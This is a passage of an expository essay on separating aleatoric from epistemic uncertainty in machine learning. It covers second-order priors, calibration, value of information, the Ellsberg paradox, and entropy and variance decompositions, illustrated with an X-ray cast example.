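# Splitting predictive uncertainty by source and stating priors over probabilities

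## Three levels of prediction and two kinds of uncertainty

Predictive uncertainty is uncertainty about how a particular case will turn out, such as whether it will rain in a given town tomorrow or whether a patient's injured wrist needs a cast. Forecasters usually express it as a single probability, which is enough for many purposes, but the same number can describe two different situations. Someone who gives a 50% chance may know the odds well and find them even, or may have almost no idea what the odds are and pick the middle because they have no reason to go higher or lower.

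Engineers, and later machine learning researchers, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. It is aleatoric (from the Latin for dice) when chance leaves the outcome open, and epistemic (from the Greek for knowledge) when the forecaster does not know the odds. In Bayesian statistics, a person expresses epistemic uncertainty by stating a prior, which is a distribution over the possible values of the unknown probability, before seeing any data. As data arrive, Bayes' rule turns the prior into an updated distribution called the posterior.

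### A label, a probability, and a distribution over probabilities

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2025) uses a medical example in which a model receives an X-ray scan and predicts whether the bone will need a cast. A model here is a program that turns an input into a prediction. Training on past examples has adjusted its internal numbers, called parameters. Predictions about the scan can take three forms.

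The simplest prediction is a label, either "cast needed" or "no cast". The data are labels too, because a doctor who looks at a scan writes down one verdict and not a percentage.

One level up, a first-order prediction gives the probability of each label, such as "50% that a cast is needed". With only two labels, it is a single number p, the probability of "cast needed". Ahdritz and colleagues treat a scan's true p as the idealised share of all doctors who would say a cast is needed, so p = 0.5 means that doctors are evenly split.

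Above that is a distribution over such probabilities, a second-order prediction. It might put most of its weight on values of p around 0.9 and a little on values as low as 0.6. Three second-order predictions are worth fixing in mind, because all of them have a mean of 0.5 and they have little else in common:

- Belief A puts all its weight on p = 0.5. Whoever holds it claims to know that the scan is ambiguous.
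- Belief B puts half its weight on p = 0 and half on p = 1. Its holder is sure that the scan is clear-cut, and that any competent doctor would read it the same way, but cannot tell which way.
- Belief C is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Its holder rules nothing out: the scan may be ambiguous, clear-cut or anything in between.

Ahdritz and colleagues contrast A with B. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast A with C, using a coin known to be fair and a coin that could have any bias. Averaging p over a belief's weights gives a first-order prediction. For B the average is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1, and for C it is the midpoint of the interval, so the prediction is 0.5 in every case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that the epistemic uncertainty has been "averaged out".

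The three beliefs lead to different predictions after a single new piece of evidence. Suppose one doctor looks at the scan and calls for a cast. Under belief A, the chance that the next doctor agrees is still 50%, because someone with belief A already knew the odds. The chance rises to 100% under B and to two thirds under C.

### Chance and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain if one knew the true outcome probabilities given the available inputs. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about those probabilities due to a lack of knowledge or data. *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) describes the first as uncertainty about what a random draw from a distribution will be, and the second as uncertainty about which distribution is relevant. In belief A, only the draw is uncertain, while in belief B, only the distribution is uncertain, because knowing the distribution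 would determine the label. In belief C, both are uncertain.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare two questions that have the same possible answers and differ only in the kind of uncertainty. They ask whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but could look the word up in a dictionary and has no comparable way to learn how the coin will land.

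The terms are much older than their use in machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to an old division over whether probability means the stable frequency of an event or a person's degree of belief. Risk analysts then adopted them to describe two parts of a model's total uncertainty. The split became official method in earthquake engineering. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of guidance from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, describes treating the two kinds separately as fundamental to that guidance. The review expects much, perhaps most, of the work in a seismic hazard analysis to go into the epistemic part. Machine-learning researchers adopted the terms in the 2010s, at first with medical decisions in mind.

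In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed. Li's *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate that randomness from historical records, so the estimate is itself uncertain and improves as the records grow.

### The border depends on the inputs and the model

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) define the two kinds of uncertainty relative to the person building the model, not as facts about the world. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (their spelling) if the modeller sees none. They hold that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". They still think the label matters, partly because ignorance that many events share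 makes those events dependent. For example, if nobody knows how strong a batch of steel is, the beams made from it will tend to hold or fail together, and an analyst who treats the beams as independent will miss that.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model's inputs. In the X-ray example, suppose a fracture and a harmless shadow look identical from the front, and half of all patients with this front view need a cast. If the model's only input is the front view, the true p is 0.5. More front views would not change it, so the uncertainty is aleatoric and belief A is correct. If the inputs also include a side view, which shows the fracture plainly, p is either 0 or 1 for each patient. Belief B is then correct for a patient whose side view nobody has taken yet. The predicted probability that the patient needs a cast is still 50%, but the uncertainty is now epistemic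 because the side view would resolve it.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a diagram in which two classes of points overlap along one feature but can be separated once the learner has a second. They add that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so extra inputs tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty while raising epistemic uncertainty. They also note that even a coin toss would not be random to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows the position and speed of every particle.

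A learner's uncertainty depends on the family of models as well as the inputs. In another of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, the learner has to separate positive from negative points by drawing a rectangle. If only upright rectangles are allowed, every rectangle that fits the data puts one new point inside and another outside, so there is no uncertainty about either. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, different rectangles that fit the same data can classify each point differently, and the learner becomes uncertain about both. A learner with stronger assumptions is less uncertain, whether or not the assumptions are true.

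That last possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to find the best model in the chosen family, and model uncertainty, which comes from not knowing whether the family contains a good model. More data reduces only approximation uncertainty. Model uncertainty is so hard to quantify that learning methods mostly assume there is none. That assumption is reasonable for very flexible models such as neural networks, but it also requires that the process generating the data doesn't change. For example, an estimate of a coin's bias is of little use for predicting the next toss if somebody may swap the coin first.

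Usage in the literature is looser than the definitions above. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how physicists and machine-learning researchers work, notes that the same work may distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty both as randomness versus ignorance and by whether further information can reduce it. These two tests give different answers for the patient with one X-ray. The review also observes that "epistemic" in machine learning usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which is narrower than ignorance in general. Those definitions avoid the worst of this confusion by specifying "given the available inputs", because the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart once the inputs are fixed.

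### Training, scoring and calibration

A model trained only on labels usually learns to produce probabilities through loss minimisation. The loss measures how badly a prediction fits the observed label, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the examples as low as possible.

Suppose ten past scans look alike to the model, so that it has to give all of them the same probability q. Doctors labelled seven of them "cast needed", which we code as 1, and three "no cast", coded as 0. Let the loss be the squared difference between q and the label, known as the Brier score. The average loss is then

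0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q².

This comes to 0.25 at both q = 0.5 and q = 0.9, and reaches its lowest value, 0.21, at q = 0.7. So training moves the model's prediction to 70%, although no doctor wrote "70%" on a scan. The ten scans are only a sample, and if the true share among all such scans is 60%, the model is off by ten percentage points. Epistemic uncertainty is about the possibility of errors like this.

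The Brier score works here because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. It is also strictly proper, which means that any other report has a higher expected loss. For example, a forecaster who believes 70% and reports q has an expected loss of 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is lowest only at q = 0.7. Some plausible losses lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between q and the label, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% but only 0.30 by reporting 100%, and so would do best to exaggerate. The other standard proper rule is the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the observed label.

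Someone who holds belief A, B or C does best under the Brier score by reporting 50%, and loses exactly 0.25 whichever label appears. The score rewards honestly reporting the mean of the belief, and the rest of the belief doesn't affect it.

Calibration is a check on finished predictions. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies over all the cases that receive the same prediction. If it assigns 50% to two hundred scans, a hundred of those patients should need casts. Calibration therefore describes groups, and a model that gave every patient the overall average rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for judging any individual case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case. Calibration also doesn't separate A from B. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that exactly half of the patients may need casts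 because every scan is ambiguous, or because half the scans show obvious fractures and the other half show obviously sound bones.

### Beta and Dirichlet distributions

For two labels, a second-order prediction is usually expressed as a Beta distribution. This distribution has two positive parameters, a and b, and gives each value of p a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Its mean is a / (a + b). Statisticians read a and b as pseudocounts, the numbers of imaginary "cast needed" and "no cast" labels already seen, respectively.

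Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it is belief C. Increasing both parameters together concentrates the weight around 0.5. Beta(50, 50) has nearly all of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and the limit is belief A. Decreasing both parameters together towards zero moves the weight towards 0 and 1, and the limit is belief B. The ratio of the parameters therefore determines the first-order prediction, while their sum determines how concentrated the distribution is around it.

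If the labels are independent draws with the same p, updating a Beta prior means adding the label counts to its parameters. Seven verdicts of "cast needed" and three of "no cast" turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(8, 4), with a mean of about 0.67. The same ten verdicts turn Beta(50, 50) into Beta(57, 53), whose mean is only about 0.52 because the prior has the weight of a hundred labels.

The Dirichlet distribution does the same for any number of labels, with one parameter per label. If the labels are "no cast", "cast" and "surgery", the uniform prior is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1). One verdict of "surgery" changes it to Dirichlet(1, 1, 2), and the mean probabilities move from a third each to 25%, 25% and 50%.

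### Only two of the levels have a ground truth

The table of levels below is from Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), with the X-ray example added. Ground truth means the fact a prediction at that level is meant to match.

| Level | Form of the prediction | X-ray example | The loss compares | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (epistemic) | a distribution over probabilities | belief A, B or C | that distribution with an observed label | none |
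| 1 (aleatoric) | a probability for each label | "50% that a cast is needed" | those probabilities with an observed label | the true probabilities |
| 0 (observational) | a label | "cast needed" | the predicted label with an observed label | the actual label |

The loss in every row uses observed labels, because labels are all we can observe. At level 1, this makes the true probability p harder to estimate, but there is still a true p to estimate. For a coin, we can estimate p as closely as we like by tossing the coin enough times. For a scan, this is harder because the data usually contain only one label per scan, so a model has to use labels from similar scans and assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities.

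At level 2, the prediction is a distribution over p. Estimating this distribution from data in the ordinary way would require a sample of different values of p for the same scan. Bengs and colleagues observe that such a sample cannot exist even in principle, because the scan has one true, fixed p. A second-order prediction describes what a learner knows about that value, so two learners with different data or different priors can justifiably hold different second-order beliefs about the same scan.

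This removes an ambiguity at level 1, where a 50% prediction may mean "the odds are even" or "no idea". A flat distribution at level 2 can only describe somebody's ignorance, because the scan itself has a single p. However, no label or set of labels contains the correct level-2 answer, so a loss cannot reward a prediction for matching it. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at this level has to be Bayesian and start from a prior. They also prove that commonly used second-order losses do not make a learner's predictions accurately reflect its ignorance.

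## When uncertainty about a probability matters, and when only its average does

Many decisions do not require a second-order prediction. A person who has to make a single decision about one outcome, and who will learn nothing more beforehand, can replace a whole belief about p with its mean without making the decision worse.

### One decision about one outcome

Suppose a doctor has to decide now whether to apply a cast. A wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. For a given p, the expected loss is 1 − p with a cast and p without one. Under belief A, both are 0.5. Under belief B, the expected loss with a cast is 1 if p = 0 and 0 if p = 1, which averages 0.5. Under belief C, the average of 1 − p over the interval is 0.5. Without a cast, the expected loss is also 0.5 under each belief, so the doctor is indifferent under all three.

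Unequal losses break the tie, but the better choice is the same under A, B and C. Suppose the loss is 5 for omitting a needed cast and 1 for applying a needless one. The expected loss is then 5p without a cast and 1 − p with one, so a doctor who knew p would apply a cast whenever p exceeded 1/6. Averaging over A, B or C gives an expected loss of 2.5 without a cast and 0.5 with one, so the doctor should apply the cast.

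The general reason is that the expected loss of an act a is

p × L(a, cast needed) + (1 − p) × L(a, no cast needed),

where L is the loss for that act and that outcome. This is a straight line in p, and the average of a straight line over any distribution equals its height at the mean. The spread of the belief drops out. No improvement in how one estimates the spread can improve a decision of this kind.

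### Kyburg and Pearl on doing without a second level

Two papers from 1987 built this arithmetic into a case against second-order probabilities altogether. Kyburg (1987), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, starts with several candidate probability functions P₁, P₂ and so on, and a second-order weight PP(Pᵢ) for the proposition that Pᵢ is the correct one. A person's own probability for an outcome w must then be the weighted average of the candidates:

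P(w) = Σᵢ PP(Pᵢ) × Pᵢ(w).

Anyone who broke this rule would have to accept bets that a cunning bettor could profit from at their expense. We can calculate an act's expected utility under each candidate and then average over the candidates. The order of summation makes no difference, so this is a single sum over pairs (i, w), each with weight PP(Pᵢ) × Pᵢ(w). These weights form an ordinary joint distribution. What we called first-order and second-order probabilities are its marginals, each found by summing over the other member of the pair.

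Kyburg thinks this holds even if the two levels are different kinds of probability. Suppose the Pᵢ are long-run frequencies for a die that may be loaded, and the weights are degrees of belief about the loading. The payoff of an even-money bet on a two at the tenth roll depends on that roll, not on the long-run frequency. The bettor therefore needs a degree of belief about that roll, which can be calculated from the joint distribution.

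Under belief A, the construction gives half the weight each to the pairs "p = 0.5, cast needed" and "p = 0.5, no cast needed". Under belief B, it gives half each to "p = 1, cast needed" and "p = 0, no cast needed". Summing over p gives a 50% chance of needing a cast in both cases, but the joint distributions are different. So Kyburg has shown that a second-order belief needs no special mathematics, but not that it can be discarded. He concedes that many joint distributions have the same marginals and that looking only at the marginals may lose information. He also allows that the two-level form may have a computational advantage, although he denies this in his abstract.

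Pearl (1987), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, begins with the difficulty of saying what a probability of a probability means. Once we have seen how an event turned out, its probability is 0 or 1, so observing the event can't verify that its probability used to be 0.5. A probability attached to that probability looks even harder to test. Bets on a single event don't help, because a rational person who believes in a two-stage lottery, in which chance first picks a distribution and then picks an outcome from it, will accept the same bets as one who believes in the equivalent one-stage lottery.

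Pearl nevertheless takes the feeling of being unsure about a probability seriously. Most people are happier to say "50% heads" of a coin from their own pocket than of one minted in a gambler's basement, and he explains the difference with an ordinary causal model. He gives the gambler's coin an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of being loaded so that p = 0.6, and a 10% chance of being loaded so that p = 0.4. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.002. The pocket coin could be loaded in the same ways, but the chance is negligible. On this account, we are more confident in a probability when it would move over a narrower range depending on whether such "contingencies" came true, and the causal model already contains the information needed to find that range.

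Pearl's longer example, which goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, is a football team whose chances depend on whether its star player is suspended, whether the pitch is dry and whether the players get a bonus. The eight combinations give probabilities of winning between 0.4 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of about 0.078. If a fan then learns that the star will play and that a forecast favours a wet pitch by four to one, the mean rises to about 0.56 and the standard deviation falls to 0.063. This is effectively a second-order distribution. Pearl objects to using a separate notation for it, and to confidence weights that come with no account of how observations produce them.

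The spread of a probability then depends on what counts as a contingency. Suppose a hidden bell rings only if a coin lands on heads. If the bell counted as a contingency, the probability of heads would be 1 if it rang and 0 if it didn't, so nobody could be confident that a fair coin is fair. Pearl therefore counts only the direct causes of the event and of the available observations, not the event's consequences. The level of detail also matters. If the model included all of Newtonian mechanics, every coin would look like belief B to anyone without the complete knowledge of Laplace's demon. De Finetti had warned that a clever choice of contingencies could produce any spread.

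A second-order belief therefore depends on which things one might find out, much as the border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the inputs. In *The Random Conditional Distribution*, Tavares, Zhang and colleagues (2019) make this choice explicit in a programming language for probability models, where the user names the variable whose uncertainty should remain visible. Someone deciding when to go mountaineering might look at how expected rain varies with the season, while someone deciding how high to climb would look at how it varies with altitude.

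### What an unknown probability might be

De Finetti held that a probability is a person's degree of belief. This makes the phrase "unknown probability" awkward, because one's own belief "cannot be unknown to oneself" (de Finetti, 1951, *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*). But statisticians often talk about events with a constant but unknown probability, so he needed to explain what they could mean.

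His answer was exchangeability. Beliefs about a sequence of trials are exchangeable if the order of the outcomes makes no difference, so that "heads, heads, tails" is exactly as probable as "heads, tails, heads". By de Finetti's representation theorem, anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence of yes-or-no trials has the same beliefs about those trials as someone who thinks they are independent with a fixed probability p, and who has a distribution over p. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) describes such beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. For example, a person who gives half their belief to "heads every time" and half to "tails every time" holds belief B, whether or not they have ever thought about p.

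This removes much of Pearl's difficulty about meaning. A distribution over p summarises what someone expects of observable sequences, so it no longer has to describe a hidden magnitude. This reading requires assuming that the order of outcomes doesn't matter. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who sets out the theorem in a recent post, doubts that rational beliefs have to be symmetrical in this way. Somebody who suspects that a coin is wearing down on one side has good reason to treat late tosses differently from early ones.

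The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the distribution a more practical reading. *Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 1995) introduces a proposition A_p, defined so that anyone who accepts it assigns probability p to the event A regardless of any other evidence. A distribution over the A_p then shows how stable the probability of A is. For example, someone might assign 50% both to a penny landing heads and to there having once been life on Mars. Evidence that would hardly change the first probability could change the second a lot, so the distribution is narrow for the penny and wide for Mars.

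In a footnote, Pearl describes a defective coin machine that illustrates the difference. Of its coins, 49% have two heads, 49% have two tails, and 2% are fair. Before a coin is tossed, its probability of heads is 50%, and a single head would raise that to 99%. If the first two tosses give a tail and a head, the coin must be fair. The probability of heads is then 50% again, but further tosses won't change it. The belief has changed from nearly B to exactly A, although its mean is the same as before the first toss.

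### Acting on a calibrated prediction

Machine-learning researchers have a newer version of the collapse to the mean, which relies on calibration. Suppose a decision-maker sees only a model's prediction, and so has to treat all cases with the prediction q alike. If the model is calibrated, a share q of those cases turn out positive, so the average loss of any act over the group is exactly the loss calculated by taking q as the true probability for each case. Choosing the act with the lowest calculated loss therefore does at least as well as any other policy based on the prediction alone, for any loss function.

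The condition "and nothing else" is strict. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions*, says that with this condition, the claim can "border on tautological". She points out that organisations usually keep a human expert involved because they expect the expert to know something the model doesn't. A doctor, for example, may have talked to the patient or noticed a swelling. To combine such evidence with the model's 50%, the doctor has to know how much the evidence should change that probability. The amount differs between beliefs A and B and can't be determined from the calibrated number alone.

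Hullman also objects that different calibrated models can give the same patient different probabilities, so calibration is a weak defence for a doctor accused of negligence towards that patient. She adds that calibrated models can differ in usefulness. In a second post, *Calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* (2024), she imagines a state of the world with two dimensions. One model predicts the first perfectly and gives no information about the second, while another does the reverse. Both are equally well calibrated, and which is better depends on the decision.

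Real models are also only roughly calibrated. Suppose a model predicts 50.1% for every patient who doesn't need a cast and 49.9% for every patient who does, with equal numbers of each. Its predictions are a tenth of a percentage point away from those of a perfectly calibrated model that always predicts 50%. But a doctor who acts whenever the prediction exceeds 50% will be wrong about every patient. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) makes a similar criticism of Distance from Calibration, a measure that can be estimated from data but carries no guarantee for decisions. The paper proposes assessing calibration over intervals of predicted probability instead, which can be estimated from data and does carry such a guarantee. With many possible labels, full calibration is infeasible because the data it needs grow exponentially with the number of labels. Zhao, Kim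 and colleagues therefore require only decision calibration, a weaker property tied to the decisions people will make with the predictions.

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers how to act on a forecast that is only partly trustworthy. A decision-maker could act as if the forecast were correct or, at the other extreme, ignore it and pick the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The paper proposes a middle course, in which the decision-maker uses the forecast to limit what the true probabilities could be, then chooses an act by considering all the probabilities that remain possible rather than a single mean.

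Hullman's post of 31 December 2024, *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, is the most direct discussion of what calibration leaves out. She accepts the argument above in full. Calibration is enough for someone who acts only on the prediction, and anyone who judges decisions purely by their average loss will find it hard to say why a model should express epistemic uncertainty at all. She also accepts the result of Bengs and colleagues that no loss of the usual kind rewards a learner for expressing this uncertainty faithfully. But she thinks that being able to separate the sources of uncertainty, and to state in a prior what one believed at the start, has scientific value "like communicating beliefs and debugging when things go wrong".

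Hullman offers this as a judgment, without experimental evidence. It is still a reasonable reply to Kyburg and Pearl, whose arguments concern what a rational agent should do with its own beliefs. But other people have to inspect a model's beliefs, and "50%" gives them only the mean. She borrows an example from a reader, Daniel Lakeland, who imagined a detector sorting photons from a distant galaxy by wavelength. A model might give a 90% chance that between 40% and 50% of the photons will land in a certain bin. If only 7% land there, the model has failed. But no observation can check the 90%, which expresses how much the modeller trusts the range. Another reader answered that researchers can sometimes check second-order predictions when several people have independently labelled the same case.

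### Paying to learn the probability

Using only the mean of the belief assumes that the doctor decides now. Often the doctor could choose to find out more first, in which case the spread of the belief matters a great deal.

In the earlier case, where a wrong call incurs a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.5 under each belief. If the doctor could learn p before deciding, the expected loss under belief A would stay at 0.5, because the doctor already knew that p = 0.5. Under belief B, it would fall to 0, because p would turn out to be 0 or 1 and the doctor would know the right call. Under belief C, the doctor would make whichever call is more likely to be right, and the expected loss would be the smaller of p and 1 − p, which averages 0.25 over the interval.

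| Belief | Expected loss, deciding now | Expected loss, learning p first | Value of learning p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Learning p is therefore worth up to half the loss from a mistake to a doctor under B, a quarter under C and nothing under A. The expected loss after learning p is the smaller of two lines, so it is no longer linear in p and peaks at 0.5. Its average over a belief is lower than its value at the belief's mean whenever the belief puts weight on both sides of 0.5.

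Learning p has value only if the belief includes values on both sides of the point where the best act changes. With the unequal losses from before, that point is p = 1/6. If the belief is confined to values between 0.4 and 0.6, the doctor would apply the cast in any case, so learning p is worth nothing. Under belief C, the information is worth about 0.08, a third of its value when the losses were equal, even though the loss from the worst mistake is now five times as large.

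Imperfect information also has value. Suppose the gambler can see only one draw from the same p, such as one coin toss before betting on the next. Under B, the draw reveals p and is worth 0.5. Under C, it moves the mean to a third or two thirds, which cuts the expected loss from a half to a third. A second draw would add nothing for this decision, since it would either confirm the first or make the gambler indifferent again.

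Pearl quotes a medical case of this kind from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient at a specialist clinic has a 10% chance of gastric cancer, judging only by how common the disease is there. The specialist may refuse to act on that estimate before asking more questions, then go ahead with an endoscopy when the estimate is still 10% because further questions would hardly change it. Pearl adds a patient who refuses to answer. The estimate can no longer change, but nobody would call it better founded than the estimate for a talkative patient who hasn't yet been questioned. The specialist is as ignorant as before and can't learn more. So the spread of a belief measures how much there is to find out, but whether to wait also depends on what the available questions could reveal and how much effort they take. With the silent patient, the specialist can only make a single decision based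 on the mean.

### Choices and bets that share a probability

Sometimes the decision itself produces the information. Suppose that an old treatment works for exactly half of all patients, and a new one works with an unknown probability p that is the same for everybody. A doctor has ten patients to treat and sees each result before treating the next. Under belief A about the new treatment, the doctor can expect at most five successes. Under belief B, the doctor should try the new treatment on the first patient. If it works, it will work for all ten. If it fails, the doctor goes back to the old treatment and can expect 4.5 successes from the other nine. These two cases are equally likely under belief B, so the doctor can expect 7.25 successes on average.

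Trying the new treatment can be right even if its mean success rate is lower. If p has a 40% chance of being 1 and a 60% chance of being 0, the new treatment's mean is 40%, against 50% for the old one, so a doctor who compares means will never use it. But trying it on the first of ten patients, then continuing with it if it works and switching to the old treatment if it fails, gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7 expected successes, compared with 5 from using the old treatment throughout. The advantage depends on having later patients who can benefit from the result, so for the tenth patient only the mean matters.

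Uncertainty about a shared probability matters even without learning if the loss depends on several outcomes together. Suppose the doctor gives all ten patients the new treatment at once, each patient for whom it fails needs a hospital bed, and the hospital has eight. The expected number of failures is five under A, B and C. But the chance of running out of beds, which takes nine or ten failures, is about 1% under A, 50% under B and 18% under C. Under A, the failures are independent, so nine or more are unlikely. Under B, the treatment fails for either all ten patients or none. A planner who knew only that the treatment has a 50% chance of failing for each patient could not tell which of these figures applies.

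Both cases are consistent with Kyburg and Pearl, because Kyburg's bettor has money on only one roll and Pearl limits his claim about betting to a single event. For ten patients, the joint distribution over all ten results determines the right plan, but ten separate statements of "50%" don't determine that distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, a distribution over p is a compact way to specify what they leave out, which is how the results depend on each other.

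### Unknown odds and the Ellsberg paradox

Many people dislike uncertainty about p even when it has no consequences for later or joint outcomes. John Maynard Keynes described a version of this problem in 1921, and Daniel Ellsberg made it famous with a 1961 paper on risk and ambiguity.

One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A person names a colour, draws a ball, and wins a prize if the ball is that colour. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whichever colour they have to name. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains it, because that probability would have to be below 50% when they name red and above 50% when they name black. In the terms used here, the first urn is belief A and the second may be something like belief C, and somebody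 who judges by the mean is indifferent between them.

The case against it rests on the sure-thing principle, which the statistician L. J. Savage made part of the foundations of expected-utility theory. If you would choose the same act whether you learned that an event happened or that it didn't, you should choose that act without knowing. Ellsberg tested a consequence of this with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. If yellow also wins in both bets, many people switch and prefer "black or yellow", which has a known probability of two thirds, to "red or yellow". Yellow adds the same prize to both bets, so by Savage's principle it shouldn't change which one people prefer.

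A coin toss gives another argument against the aversion. Someone facing the urn of unknown composition can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to name. Their chance of winning is then exactly 50% whatever the urn contains, the same as with the known urn, so it is hard to see why they should pay to avoid the unknown one.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that the person has no grounds for any particular weights on the possible urns. They say an honest belief may be a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions without weights on its members. A cautious person could then judge each bet by the distribution in the set that is worst for that bet. If every mixture of colours is possible, the lowest chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is 0, and so is the lowest chance of drawing black, so the person prefers the known urn for both bets. This accounts for the choices in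 Ellsberg's experiment but requires giving up Savage's principle. De Finetti would have rejected the premise, because he held that nobody can reach a conclusion without a prior opinion. He did see a use for sets of priors when several people, each with a different single prior, must agree on a decision rule. One rule is then better than another if everyone in the group prefers it.

The dispute is partly about what the person knows. Someone who holds belief C has put weights on the possible urns, and for a single draw those weights come to 50%. If they still avoid the urn, they are showing a preference for known odds, and the sure-thing principle counts against it. Someone who cannot defend any weights has a better reason to avoid it. Some ordinary reasons for caution are also consistent with Savage's theory. The person who filled the urn may be taking the other side of the bet, in which case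 the chance of winning is probably below 50%. And outside the laboratory, people seldom face an unknown probability just once, so a habit of asking for known odds may come from situations like the hospital's, where an unknown p puts all ten patients at risk together.

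## Formulas that split predictive uncertainty into components

If every wrong call has a loss of 1, learning p before deciding removes none of the doctor's expected loss under belief A, all of it under B and half of it under C. The loss that learning p removes comes from epistemic uncertainty, and the rest comes from aleatoric uncertainty.

The standard formulas for splitting predictive uncertainty follow the same logic but replace the doctor's losses with a general measure of uncertainty. They start from a second-order prediction, regardless of how it was produced.

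### Entropy

The most common measure is Shannon entropy. For a label with probability p, it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

in units called bits. A label with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, a label with p = 0.9 has about 0.47, and a certain label has 0. This is also the expected log-loss (with logarithms to base 2) of a forecaster who knows p and reports it.

Write p̄ for the mean of the belief and E for an average over the belief. The split is then:

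- total = h(p̄)
- aleatoric = E[h(p)]
- epistemic = h(p̄) − E[h(p)]

Someone who knew p would still face an entropy of h(p). The forecaster doesn't know p, so the aleatoric score averages h(p) over their belief about p. The epistemic score is the total minus the aleatoric score. It is never negative, because h is concave and so its average is at most its value at the mean of p.

All three beliefs have a mean of 0.5, so each has a total uncertainty of 1 bit. Under A, the only possible value of p has an entropy of 1, so the aleatoric score is 1 and the epistemic score is 0. Under B, both possible values of p have an entropy of 0, so the aleatoric score is 0 and the epistemic score is 1. Under C, the average of h over the whole interval is 1/(2 ln 2), so the aleatoric score is about 0.72 and the epistemic score is about 0.28.

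The epistemic score is the mutual information between the label and p, the average amount we learn about one by learning the other. It is the same in both directions. Under C, learning p lowers the entropy of the label from 1 bit to an average of 0.72, a reduction of 0.28 bits. In the other direction, seeing one label changes the belief about p from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 1) or Beta(1, 2). The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is also 0.28 bits for either change. Under B, a single label is enough to determine p, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

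Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trace the use of this split to Neil Houlsby and colleagues in 2011 and to later work by Stefan Depeweg. Houlsby's group used mutual information to choose which examples to label next, looking for the label that would be most informative about a model's parameters. Later researchers instead used it to measure uncertainty about the label. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits that step to Depeweg and colleagues, while Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, credit it to Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis.

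With an ensemble, the averages run over its members. Suppose two models give probabilities of 20% and 80%. The mean is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and the remaining 0.28 bits measure their disagreement. Belief C has the same scores to two decimal places, even though it allows all values of p and the two models allow only two, so the scores do not identify a belief. Wimmer and colleagues add that ensembles of neural networks usually have only five to ten members because training takes a lot of computation, so they are likely to miss values of p that should have a little weight.

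### Variance

Variance gives a second split, which needs no logarithms. If we code the label as 1 or 0, its variance is p̄(1 − p̄). The law of total variance divides this into the average variance that remains once p is known and the variance of p itself:

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

We can check this by expanding the first term on the right to p̄ − E[p²]. Since E[p²] equals p̄² + Var(p), adding Var(p) gives p̄ − p̄². The first term on the right is the aleatoric score and the second is the epistemic score.

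The total is 0.25 for each of the three beliefs, the same as the expected Brier score of someone who reports 50%. It is all aleatoric under A and all epistemic under B. Under C, the epistemic part is 1/12, the variance of the uniform distribution, and the aleatoric part is the remaining 1/6.

This split is older in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a label. Each candidate model then gives a mean μ and a noise variance σ², and the law of total variance becomes

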